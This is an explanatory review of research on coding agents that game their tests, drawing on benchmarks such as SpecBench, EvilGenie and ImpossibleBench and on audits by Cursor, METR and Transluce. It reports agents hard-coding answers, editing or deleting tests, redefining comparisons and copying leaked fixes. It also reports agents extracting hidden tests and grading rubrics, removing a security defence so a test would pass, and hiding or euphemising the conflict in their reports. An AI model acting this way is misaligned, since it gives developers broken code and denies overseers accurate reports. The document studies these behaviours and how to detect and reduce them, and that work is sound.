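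The compiler passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The tests and the harness were unchanged, and the compiler would handle a tested program the same way in normal use. It was useless because people need a compiler to work on new programs.

Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The outer program discarded this compiler and kept the table because it selected versions by their score on the visible tests. The agent came up with the exploit, but the selection rule made it the final product. A developer who runs an agent many times and keeps the version that passes the most tests applies the same rule.

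More attempts did not reliably close the gap either, and in several settings the worst gaps grew as the search went on. An earlier study by the same researchers, which *SpecBench* includes as an appendix, found a similar pattern in attempts to speed up GPU programs. The difference between success on the visible measure and in realistic use rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

### Is every gap reward hacking?

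*SpecBench* treats any positive gap as evidence of reward hacking. That is a broad use of the term, because tests that combine features are also harder. If an honest programmer's features each work 95% of the time, independently, a test that needs five of them would pass only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵), which gives a gap of 18 points without any gaming. This can't explain the whole result, since many programs passed nearly all the visible tests, but it shows that the gap doesn't directly measure cheating.

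*SpecBench* includes a case study of a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 built under human supervision, using a public suite of more than 900 test programs. The compiler was developed independently of *SpecBench*. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points.

Nearly all of the gap came from programs that a C compiler should reject, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. The public suite checks that valid programs run properly, but not that invalid programs produce errors. *SpecBench* concludes that even careful, supervised development can lead to reward hacking. It seems more natural to say that the tests omitted part of the specification and nobody noticed. In an obstacle analysis, the gap is an estimate of how badly the assumption of representative tests fails, whatever the cause.

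### A benchmark that looks for cheating itself

*EvilGenie* searches more directly for cheating. It takes 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest tasks, and makes the tests easy to exploit. The agent works for up to ten minutes in a directory with the problem statement, a solution template, a file of test cases and the script that runs them. It can read and edit all four files. The experimenters set aside a random 30% of the test cases, up to ten, as held-out tests without telling the agent.

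Three detectors look for reward hacking. One runs the held-out tests and flags any solution that passes all the visible tests but fails a held-out one. Another flags edits to the test files. The third gives the problem and the final code to a language model, which classifies the code as a legitimate attempt, a heuristic solution or a reward hack. People reviewed the flagged cases.

Heuristic solutions use some real method but do not solve the general problem. One kind tries every possibility when the input is small and returns 0 when it is large, because 0 is often right. *EvilGenie* classifies heuristic solutions as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking.

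The table gives the results for three commercial agents on the 145 problems whose tests were fair.

| Agent | Honest and right | Honest but wrong | Hard-coded answers | Heuristic | Edited the tests | Deleted the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 77.2% | 21.4% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | 42.1% | 35.2% | 2.1% | 20.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 58.6% | 37.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% | 3.4% |

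Hard-coding was rare on these problems, occurring in one run by Codex and three by Claude Code. Gemini CLI deleted test files only after its solution had passed, apparently to tidy up. On the other nine problems, where the tests rejected some valid answers or contained errors, the three agents hard-coded answers in four, three and two cases respectively.

*EvilGenie* also ran ten models in the same set-up. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stood out for its reward hacking on the fair problems, which agrees with Anthropic's account. Later Anthropic reasoning models hacked less, but there was no clear trend across all developers. Hacking generally fell as models solved more of the problems, so the results don't rule out that hacking by newer models has only shifted to harder tasks.

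### Why held-out tests helped in one study and not the other

*SpecBench* depends entirely on held-out tests, but in *EvilGenie* such tests added little to what the language-model judge found. Across all problems, 14 solutions passed the visible tests and failed a held-out one. Seven of these were reward hacks and three were heuristic solutions, but the other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case. The held-out tests missed three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions, which passed every test. They also did not help detect agents that hard-coded a few answers but still failed the visible tests.

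With GPT-5 as the judge, the third detector missed no known hack on the fair problems and raised one false alarm. This is a good result, but there were only 12 known hacks to find. People reviewed 27 problems and assumed that most of the unflagged solutions were legitimate, so a hack that escaped every detector would not count as a miss.

The main reason for the difference is how the two studies chose their held-out tests. *EvilGenie* drew them at random from the same set as the visible tests, so they omit whatever that set omits. If a set of 30 tests has no large inputs, the nine that *EvilGenie* sets aside will have none either, and a program that always returns 0 for large inputs will pass. Tests held out at random can show that a program memorised particular inputs, but not that the whole set represents real use poorly. *SpecBench* wrote its held-out tests to cover something the visible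 tests mostly leave out.

The programs also differ in length. A judge can read a contest solution in full and easily spot a list of expected answers. Finding two SQL features that do not work together in a 30,000-line program would be much harder. *EvilGenie* itself predicts that judges will do worse on larger projects, and cites a study in which they did.

Finally, the studies measure different things. *EvilGenie* assesses whether each solution is a hack, so an honest program that fails a held-out test is a false alarm. *SpecBench* defines reward hacking by the gap between results on the visible and held-out tests. Under that definition, the same program would count as a true finding, and *SpecBench* could not have found that held-out tests add little.

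### Does the analysis need to separate hacks from mistakes?

Many solutions fall between a table of hashed test programs, which has no honest purpose, and a missed edge case, which is an ordinary mistake. *EvilGenie* reproduces code that calculates an answer, checks whether it is close to particular numbers such as 33.4 and 929.0, and then prints those numbers in a fixed format. In two similar cases, the judge called the code a reward hack, but the human reviewers disagreed because the program had calculated the right answer before matching the number of decimals the test required.

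One way to distinguish code fitted to the tests from an ordinary mistake is to ask whether the agent would have written the same code given different tests of the same kind. The lookup table would have had different entries, so it was fitted to the tests. A programmer who forgot about empty lists would probably have forgotten them with the other tests too. A program that returns 0 for large inputs is harder to classify, because the agent might have chosen 0 after seeing how often it was the expected output, or might have had no better idea.

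An analyst can tell that the developer's goal has failed without deciding whether the solution was a hack or an honest mistake. On *EvilGenie*'s fair problems, nine solutions passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Two had hard-coded answers, three were heuristics and four were honest attempts. A developer who accepted any of the nine would have code that fails on some input the specification covers. Honest attempts were the largest of the three groups, though the numbers are tiny.

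The analyst also doesn't need to count every hack as an obstacle. Of Claude Code's 30 heuristic solutions to these problems, 24 failed the visible tests. A developer who accepts only passing code would have rejected those 24, so they could not have obstructed the goal of correct code.

The distinction matters when a developer tries to fix the problem. More visible tests should help an agent that lacks information, but an agent that is memorising answers can add the new answers to its table. *SpecBench* tried showing agents some tests that combine features. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task, but it rose by 25 points on the C compiler task and hardly changed on several others, so a developer can't assume that more tests will close it. *SpecBench* attributes the failures mostly to the difficulty of the programs, not to cheating.

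### When the agent copies a correct fix

Code can also match the tests because the agent found the official answer. Rogero cites Cursor's June 2026 audit, which Jain describes in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. The audit used SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of problems that programmers have already solved in public projects.

The auditor model, which did not know which runs had passed, classified 63% of successful solutions as using a retrieved fix. It found that agents retrieved fixes in two main ways. In 57% of all runs, the agent copied the fix almost word for word from the public web. In 9%, it searched the project's version history, which still contained the later change that fixed the bug. SWE-bench has since removed such later changes from its own files, but Cursor used older copies.

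One agent, working on a different benchmark, tried to reproduce a bug from 2019 with a copy of the program already installed on the machine. The bug did not appear, because that copy was newer than the fix. The agent concluded that somebody had already solved the problem and started looking for the solution.

All five assumptions about the tests can hold in such runs, so the developer's goal can still be met. The only false assumption was the sixth, that the agent could not access the answer, and only the evaluator needs that one to hold.

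One exception in the audit was an agent that obtained the hidden test files and hard-coded the error message they checked for. This is also special-casing, and it was possible because the agent could see the hidden tests. It can leave the developer with wrong code and give the evaluator a misleading score.

### What happened when Cursor put the answers out of reach

Cursor then built a stricter harness. Before the agent starts, the harness deletes the project's version history and replaces it with a single entry for the current state. It restores the original history only for scoring. It also blocks network access, except through a proxy that lets the agent download software packages from an approved list of sites.

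| Model | SWE-bench Pro, standard → strict | SWE-bench Multilingual, standard → strict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% → 73.0% | 91.2% → 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 74.7% → 54.0% | 79.2% → 71.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 Max | fell by less than 1 point | 76.3% → 76.1% |

Jain concludes that newer, more sophisticated models hack far more than older ones, but notes that GPT models did not show the same increase. Cursor has an interest in this argument because the company promotes its own benchmark built from private code, but its own model had the largest drop in the study. The size of the drops also depends on the prompt, and telling a model to keep working without stopping led to more hacking attempts.

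Opus 4.8 Max's score fell less than the 63% figure might suggest. If 63% of its successes used a retrieved fix, those successes made up about 55 points of its 87.1% score. The score fell by only 14 points in the strict harness, so the model apparently solved about three quarters of those tasks without the lookup. This estimate is rough because it compares separate runs and depends on the auditor's judgement. The strict harness also blocks honest uses of the web, such as reading documentation, so some of the 14 points may have nothing to do with copied answers.

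Other evaluators have found similar leaks. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026) reports that another model, GLM-5.2, scored 21.48 points lower with controls against hacking. The harness in the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* also removes the version history, but it blocks a list of GitHub addresses instead of allowing only approved sites. Agents can therefore still reach copies on other sites, and one agent in Cursor's study found a fix and the hidden tests on such a copy. The Center for AI Safety warns that stronger models may find ways around its changes.

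A harness cannot remove what a model learned in training. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, which concerns a related benchmark, found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. The lower scores in Cursor's table may therefore still include remembered answers. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* also estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken, which makes the scores less reliable.

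Some evaluators should not try to keep the answers from the agent. As Jain points out, an evaluation may be meant to measure how well an agent uses everything available in a real project, including its history and the web. Finding an existing fix is then part of the ability being tested, and the evaluator can drop the sixth assumption.

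## Cases in which no honest code could pass the tests

Suppose a developer mistakenly writes a test that expects `is_prime(7)` to be false. A correct `is_prime` will then fail the tests. In most of the earlier cases, honest code could have passed, but the agent found another way. Here the assumption that the tests are correct is false before the agent starts work. This is an obstacle in the ordinary sense, because no agent can make the tests pass while following the specification.

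Biyani and Dvijotham (2026), in *SpecGuard*, call such a task conflicted. Write Spec(f) for "the code f does what the description requires" and Test(f) for "f passes the supplied tests". In slightly simplified form, their condition is

¬∃f: Spec(f) ∧ Test(f)

In these cases, no code can be honest and also pass the tests. An agent that passes anyway has found a way around the obstacle, which usually breaks a second assumption.

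### One wrong test, or two that contradict each other

The exception is the simplest kind of special-casing. If a single test wrongly expects false for 7, the agent can add a line that returns false for 7. The tests are unchanged, the reported result is accurate, and the code behaves the same in use as it does under test. Only the assumption that the tests are correct has failed, but the developer still gets wrong code, which the agent could have avoided by correcting the test.

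Now suppose one test expects true for 7 and another expects false. A special case for 7 no longer helps, because a function that gives one answer per input must fail one of the tests. If the harness ran the supplied tests and faithfully reported that both passed, the code gave two different answers for 7, so it can't consistently do in use what it did under test. If contradictory tests are reported as passing, then, at least one of three further assumptions has failed: that the tests were unchanged, that the verdict was faithful, or that the code behaves the same in use as under test.

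### How ImpossibleBench makes tasks impossible

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses tasks of both kinds to measure how often agents exploit tests. The tasks come from LiveCodeBench, the contest problems that *EvilGenie* also uses, and SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks in which an agent fixes a reported problem in a public Python project. Claude Sonnet 4 altered the tests. A "one-off" change alters the expected result of one test, such as from 2 to 3 in a task about counting certain integers. A "conflicting" change duplicates a check and gives the copy a different expected result.

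For SWE-bench, the researchers ran each altered test on the original human fix and on the project without any fix, expecting it to fail both times. If the human fix passes, the change has not created a contradiction, and if the unfixed project passes, an agent could "cheat" by doing nothing. They removed the 8.8% of one-off changes and 3.4% of conflicting changes that failed this check, along with tasks whose original fix did not work in their environment. This left 349 tasks in each variant. They did not run the check on the 103 LiveCodeBench tasks in each variant, because those had no standard solutions.

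Even this check can't show that every honest solution fails. In one of the paper's examples, from the astronomy library Astropy, an error message should name a missing attribute, `random_attr`, and not the property `prop` in which the program looked for it. The altered test requires the message to match both names. But the test only looks for each name somewhere in the message, so a message that mentions both would pass, and might even be reasonable.

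The conference version of *ImpossibleBench* acknowledges that a language model wrote the changes and that the quality checks do not fully guarantee their consistency. Some of the passes counted as cheating may therefore have been honest.

### How often the 2025 models cheated

The experiment covered eight models, all from 2025: four from OpenAI (GPT-4.1, GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini), three from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1), and Qwen3-Coder. Agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, with feedback on which tests had failed. Their instructions were not to modify the tests, and to stop if they found a flawed one rather than tailor the code to it. Zhong and colleagues counted any pass as cheating.

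On one-off SWE-bench, GPT-5 cheated in 76% of tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 in 48% and o3 in 39%. On conflicting SWE-bench, the rates were 54% for GPT-5, 50% for Opus 4.1 and 49% for o3. On one-off LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 cheated in only three of 103 tasks (2.9%).

The difference between the two benchmarks may exist partly because the agents had a full set of tools on SWE-bench but only submitted code on LiveCodeBench. More tools generally led to more cheating, though o3 was an exception on LiveCodeBench.

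More capable models tended to cheat more, but the newer Claude models cheated less than Sonnet 3.7. The easier a SWE-bench task was in its original form, the more often agents cheated on the impossible version. The researchers suggest that on hard tasks, agents need to understand a lot of code before they can cheat.

These rates do not measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work. As *Reward Hacking Benchmark* points out, ImpossibleBench tests whether an agent will fabricate a pass when no honest solution exists. An agent that does so may still choose an honest solution when one exists.

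### Four ways to pass an impossible test

Zhong and colleagues found four kinds of cheating. Each breaks the assumption that the tests are correct and one other assumption, which the table lists with an example.

| Kind of cheating | Example | Further assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the tests | Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed an assertion in a test for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library | Unchanged tests |
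| Redefining comparison | GPT-5 put an error code inside an object that counts as equal to any text | Faithful verdict |
| Recording state | Claude Sonnet 3.7 counted the calls to a function and returned a different database name on the second call | Same behaviour |
| Special-casing | GPT-4.1 made an object return the expected text when a program asked for the attribute named in the test | None, if the code does the same in use |

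Cheating methods differed sharply by developer. On conflicting SWE-bench, GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods in more than 14% of their cheating runs, while the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of theirs. On the one-off variant, OpenAI's models mostly special-cased, and the others again mostly edited the tests. The OpenAI models' greater use of special-casing there makes sense for models that avoid editing tests, because an ordinary special case can satisfy one wrong test but not two contradictory ones.

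Claude Opus 4 classified the transcripts after being told that each contained cheating, so it had little reason to look for innocent explanations. There may have been one in the scikit-learn case. According to the conference version of *ImpossibleBench*, the agent fixed the reported bug correctly and confirmed the fix with its own script. It then ran the official tests, worked out that one assertion made no sense, and reversed it. The agent disobeyed two instructions, but its change corrected the test, and it disclosed the change in its final summary.

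In a task on the web framework Django, Claude Opus 4.1 had to replace two outdated option names with newer ones. Its first version correctly preferred the new name for the database when both the old and new names were present. After the altered test failed, it changed the code to prefer the old name and justified the change as backward compatibility. A language model monitoring for cheating accepted this explanation. It is unclear whether Opus 4.1 invented the excuse or misunderstood the task.

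Such explanations help account for the monitors' mixed results. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 detected 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench. On SWE-bench, where programs span many files, Sonnet 4 detected only 42–50% and Opus 4 57–65%.

### What changed the cheating rate

Zhong and colleagues tried four interventions. The first was stricter wording, which they tested with four prompts on conflicting LiveCodeBench. The loosest prompt asked the agent to implement the specification, pass all the tests and leave the tests unchanged. The next omitted the request to pass the tests. GPT-5 and o3 cheated in more than 85% of tasks under both prompts. The strictest prompt, which told the agent to stop at a flawed test and not tailor the code to it, reduced the cheating rate to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3, with no significant effect on performance on the original tasks.

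The prompt's wording made much less difference on conflicting SWE-bench. GPT-5 cheated in 66% of tasks with a looser prompt and 54% with the strict one, and Claude Opus 4.1 in 55% and 50%. A prompt that reduces cheating on small, self-contained functions may therefore not work as well on a large project.

The second intervention, hiding the tests, reduced successful cheating almost to zero but also lowered performance on the original tasks. The third, making the tests read-only, restored that performance and blocked edits to the tests. It worked particularly well for Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by making such edits. It did not stop models from special-casing tests or redefining comparisons.

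Neither measure corrects the faulty test. If the developer hides a test that expects `is_prime(7)` to return false, the agent can no longer fit its code to that test, but a correct `is_prime` still fails it. The result is still misleading, though it is now a failure instead of a pass. This helps if the failure leads somebody to check the test, but not if the developer rejects the code or a training process penalises it.

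The fourth intervention let the agent report an error in the task by submitting the text "flag_for_human_intervention", which ended the run. On conflicting SWE-bench, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss of performance on the original tasks. The change was much smaller for Opus 4.1.

This effect was large even though the strict prompt already instructed agents to stop at a flawed test. But the program running the agents kept them working for a fixed number of turns and showed them which tests had failed, so stopping didn't end the task. Feedback also seems to have increased cheating slightly. Averaged across models, allowing several submissions raised the pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on the conflicting ones from 33% to 38%.

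### Results for the models of 2026

Newer models still cheat on impossible tasks, at rates that vary widely between models and set-ups. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested three current Claude models on Impossible-LiveCodeBench. On the one-off variant, Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated in 39 of 90 runs (43%), Claude Opus 5.5 in 5 of 90 (5.6%) and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 2 of 60 (3.3%). None of the three models passed a conflicting task.

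On SWE-bench tasks altered in the same style, Biyani and Dvijotham report an 81% cheating rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model. They also describe a case in which a wrong test led to a security hole. The task explicitly asked the agent to keep a defence that resets a user's session identifier, which stops an attacker from planting a known identifier and using it to take over the session. The altered test failed while the defence was there, so the agent removed the defence and reported that all tests passed.

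*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* used its own set of 20 small tasks, such as recognising palindromes and converting Roman numerals, each with one wrong test. The table shows results from 120 runs per model. Some runs added pressure or a warning that a human would review the changes.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Runs in which the agent edited the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0 |
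| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 9 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% | 18 |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 0 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in this experiment but cheated in 43% of Ghosh's one-off tasks. Perhaps an agent can easily see that a test for a palindrome is wrong but is less sure about a hard contest problem, where its own solution could be at fault. Ghosh's instructions also allowed edits to the tests, while this experiment's did not. Whatever the reason, a model's cheating rate in one experiment is weak evidence of what it will do with a wrong test elsewhere.

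The table also suggests that write-protecting the tests would now prevent little of this cheating. Only 27 of the 467 cheating runs involved an edited test file, and in the rest the agent changed its solution to satisfy the incorrect test.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found in *It's Just a Small Weapon* that training can produce this tendency. They trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, in coding environments that rewarded hacks, and its cheating rate on Impossible-LiveCodeBench rose from 3% to 38%. Models first trained to follow a rule against gaming evaluations also learned to cheat.

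### How common wrong tests are in practice

An experimenter can make every task impossible. The best-known evidence on wrong tests that nobody planted is OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500. In the new audit, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description in 59.4% of the problems:

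- Narrow tests (35.5%) insist on a particular implementation. In one task for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentions this name, so a fix that works but uses another name fails.
- Wide tests (18.8%) check for functions that the description leaves out. In one task for the mathematics library SymPy, the original change fixed three problems and the tests cover all three, but the description mentions only one.
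- Other flaws account for the remaining 5.1%.

The 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that a strong model often failed, and wrong tests are one reason for failing. It amounts to about 82 flawed problems, or at least 16% of the 500, which is still a lot for a set that experts had already screened for these flaws.

Narrow and wide tests also differ from the tests in ImpossibleBench, because code that follows the description can pass them if it happens to use the right name or fixes the other two problems as well. They can make correct code fail, but they do not require wrong code. They are therefore obstacles to passing and to the evaluator's aim that an agent should fail only if it could not solve the task, but they are less of a threat to a developer who wants correct code.

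The tests in SWE-bench Verified are hidden, so an agent cannot simply fit its code to them, but it may still know what they require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model mentioned in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1. The flawed tests rewarded the model for remembering the project's history, which contradicts the assumption that the answer is out of reach.

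Contradictions between a task's instruction and its tests appear to be much rarer than tests that require something the instruction never states. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro with automated audits and 23 engineers. They classified 15 tasks (2%) as contradictions and 141 (19%) as having unstated requirements. In one contradiction, the instruction specified an "Element" as input, but the test supplied a "Document". The count of contradictions may be slightly low because each task is listed only under the fault that its main repair addressed.

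Benchmarks may not be typical of ordinary projects. Benchmark builders pair a test that programmers wrote for one change with a description that somebody else wrote, which creates mismatches the original programmers never had. On the other hand, professional reviewers have not checked most private test suites. Biyani and Dvijotham collected 22 naturally occurring conflicts from recent public projects, which show that conflicts happen outside benchmarks but not how often.

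### Misconduct, or two instructions that conflict?

An agent cannot both follow a specification and pass a test that contradicts it. Calling it "cheating" to satisfy the test assumes that the specification comes first. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026), which examines agents that rebuild existing applications, puts the fault in the test. In one of its examples, an automatically generated test typed into a web page before the page was ready, and the input was lost, which would not have happened to a real user. On this view, a compliant agent implements whatever it receives, including the mistakes.

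The best evidence for this view is an additional experiment in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*. The original instructions asked for code that followed the specification and passed every test, without saying which mattered more. The researchers added that the specification took priority, that the agent should leave any test that contradicted it failing and explain the conflict, and that reporting a conflict was an acceptable outcome. With this addition, none of the seven models cheated in 280 runs. In the matching runs without it, five of the models cheated, doing so in 88% of their runs.

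This shows that the models could deal with the conflict honestly, but the missing priority may not have been the only cause, because the addition also told the agents exactly what to do and made failure acceptable. ImpossibleBench provides some evidence against explaining the cheating purely by conflicting instructions. Its second-loosest prompt asked only for code that followed the specification, not for passing tests, yet GPT-5 and o3 cheated in more than 85% of conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. However, they received a list of failed tests after each attempt, which they may have treated as an implicit request to pass.

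The agents' reports to the user are harder to excuse, because an agent that makes a defensible choice between two instructions has no obvious reason to leave that choice out of its report. According to *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, the agent recognised the conflict in its reasoning in 97% of the 467 cheating runs, and in 34% it called its own approach a hack, hard-coding or cheating. It explained the conflict clearly in only 30% of the final reports. GPT-5.6 Sol described one special case as a "calibration expectation". Gemini 3.6 Flash never gave a clear explanation, while Kimi K3 gave one in 84% of its cheating runs and asked for the test to be corrected.

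These tasks were tiny and had obvious errors, so agents in large projects may recognise fewer conflicts. When Biyani and Dvijotham asked GPT-5.6 Sol to judge whether altered SWE-bench tasks contained conflicts, it missed 39.8% of them, even though it had access to the code and tests and they took the majority vote of five judgements. An agent that trusts the test because it missed the conflict has made a mistake rather than knowingly hidden the conflict.

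It seems reasonable to call a case misconduct if the agent breaks an explicit rule or conceals a conflict it has noticed, and to treat other cases as faults in the instructions or the tests. Misconduct in this sense does not always coincide with failing the developer's goal. The scikit-learn agent broke an explicit rule by editing the test, but it left correct code and said what it had done. Kimi K3 obeyed the rule against editing and usually explained the conflict clearly, but its code was wrong, and a developer who looked only at the verdict would have accepted it.

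## Estimating how often each obstacle occurs

To decide which obstacle to deal with first, a developer needs to estimate how likely each one is and how badly it damages the goal. Write-protecting the test files achieves little if the agent never edits them, and a rare obstacle can matter more than a common one if it lets a security hole into a bank's software.

### From single estimates to a rate for the goal

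Van Lamsweerde and Letier's method included estimating how often each obstacle occurs, but gave little guidance on how to do it. Cailliau's doctoral thesis, *Software Requirements Engineering* (2018), which van Lamsweerde supervised, provides the missing calculation.

Cailliau starts by allowing a goal to hold in only a percentage of cases. British ambulance standards, for example, required crews to respond to 75% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. This minimum is the goal's required satisfaction rate. The analyst compares it with a computed satisfaction rate, which comes from the bottom of the obstacle tree. People who know the system estimate the probability of each leaf (the most specific obstacles), using records if there are any and judgement if not. The analyst combines these into probabilities for the broader obstacles, and then for the goals that they obstruct. Cailliau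 calls the shortfall the violation severity:

violation severity = required rate − computed rate

If a goal must be met in 95% of cases and the computed rate is 70%, the violation severity is 25 percentage points. The critical obstacles are those that cause most of this shortfall.

Estimation starts with the leaf obstacles because specific situations are easier to judge. A team can search its session logs for deleted tests, but would struggle to say how often its tests are "unreliable". Cailliau recommends asking several experts who draw on different sources and combining their answers mathematically, which tends to be more accurate than having them agree on a number. The thesis separates uncertainty about what the system will do from uncertainty about the estimate. More data reduces only the second kind, which is large for coding agents.

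Cailliau defines a goal's satisfaction rate as the lowest probability, in any state of the system, that the goal is satisfied, not the average. If accepted code is correct in 99% of easy tasks and 80% of hard ones, the rate is 80%. This conservative definition suits coding agents, which tend to hack more on hard tasks.

### A worked example with five obstacles

Suppose a team gives an agent hard tasks and wants at least 95% of the code the team accepts to be correct. The probabilities below are made up for illustration.

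The team estimates that the agent changes an expected result in 2% of accepted tasks and that a quarter of these changes hide wrong code, so this leaf obstacle has a probability of 0.5%. The team also estimates a 0.5% probability for deleted or skipped tests that hide wrong code. If the two are independent, the probability that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.995², or about 1%. This is the estimate for the broader obstacle, "a change to the tests let wrong code through". The team estimates the other four in the same way.

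| Assumption whose failure lets wrong code through | Probability | Goal's rate if the team removes only this obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful verdict | 0.5% | 90.7% |
| Unchanged tests | 1% | 91.2% |
| Same behaviour | 0.5% | 90.7% |
| Representative tests | 6% | 96.1% |
| Correct tests | 2% | 92.1% |

If all five obstacles are independent, the probability that none of them occurs is

0.995 × 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.94 × 0.98 ≈ 0.903

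The five obstacles are domain-complete, which means the goal can fail only if at least one of them occurs. The goal's computed rate is therefore also 90.3%, which is 4.7 points below the required 95%.

Only one of the five repairs, fixing the unrepresentative tests, is enough by itself. If the team completely eliminated the other four obstacles, it would still reach only 94%. If the true figure for unrepresentative tests were 4% instead of the estimated 6%, eliminating the other four would be enough.

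The calculation counts a misplaced button and a security flaw in a login page equally. A team that wants to treat them differently can set a separate goal for security-critical code and require that it be met perhaps 99.9% of the time.

### Why independence fails

Cailliau's running example is a cooling system in which a valve must open and a pump must start. Both fail without electricity, so their failures are not independent. A hard task can similarly be a common cause of two obstacles for a coding agent, because an agent that cannot find a solution may be more likely both to edit a test and to special-case one.

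How often the obstacles coincide hardly affects the total when their probabilities are small. If the five obstacles never coincided, their probabilities would add up to 10% and the goal would be met 90% of the time. If they coincided as often as possible, the rate would be 94%, which is still below the team's target.

Dependence matters much more for predicting the effect of a repair. Suppose the team write-protects its test files, which removes the 1% obstacle. If the obstacles are independent, the goal's rate rises from 90.3% to 91.2%. But suppose the agent instead special-cases the test in 80% of the cases where it would have changed the test to hide wrong code. The obstacle of unrepresentative tests then grows from 6% to 6.8%, and the goal's rate rises only to 90.4%.

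There is good evidence that agents change routes like this. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models 20 tasks from the open-source projects Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM, with three runs per task. The agents could only read files, had no network access, and worked on copies whose version history contained no later fixes. Nearly every model looked for the answer anyway. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash searched the stored history for a future fix, tried the network, and looked for cached copies of the source code. It then gave up the search and planned its own solution.

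That last step shows that a blocked agent may return to honest work, but Gui's experiment does not establish how often this happens. The experiment also counts fairly mild actions as attempts, such as listing the source code installed on the machine. Since none of the attempts could succeed, they show what agents try but don't measure how often evaluators get a misleading score.

A ban can have the same effect as a technical block. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) told agents not to read the files in a folder that held the solution and the tests. One agent, GLM-5.2, ran the scripts in the folder, then reasoned that the instruction prohibited reading them but not running them.

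### METR's measurements in 2026

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, covers February and March. According to Rogero, it found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of MirrorCode, a set of coding tasks. The model tried elaborate ways to steal the grading rubric from the testing software. The 80% figure counts attempted hacks, whether or not they succeeded, and applies to one model on one unfinished set of tasks.

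In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had run on the same harness. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one case, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR thinks the wording of the prompts and tasks can affect the rate.

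The evaluation is unusually informative about severity. METR was measuring the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
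| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

METR does not regard any of these as a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, so cheating can badly damage an evaluation even if it is confined to a limited set of tasks.

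### Rates in real coding sessions

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Transluce's study of real sessions, comes closest to measuring ordinary use. The rates mentioned earlier, 1.9% for severe monitor evasion and 1.8% for severe overselling, come from nearly 5,000 sessions by open-source developers. In more than 3,600 of Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%.

Claude Opus 5 judged each session against a written rubric. GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against each severe verdict and could overturn it. Transluce designed this procedure mainly to avoid false alarms, and counted a case as severe only if the transcript alone could prove it. The true rates may therefore be higher.

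The large difference between the two groups of sessions makes 2% an unreliable estimate of the rate for coding agents in general. Many sessions contain no review or test to evade. The users, projects and models also differed, so Transluce warns against using its data to compare models.

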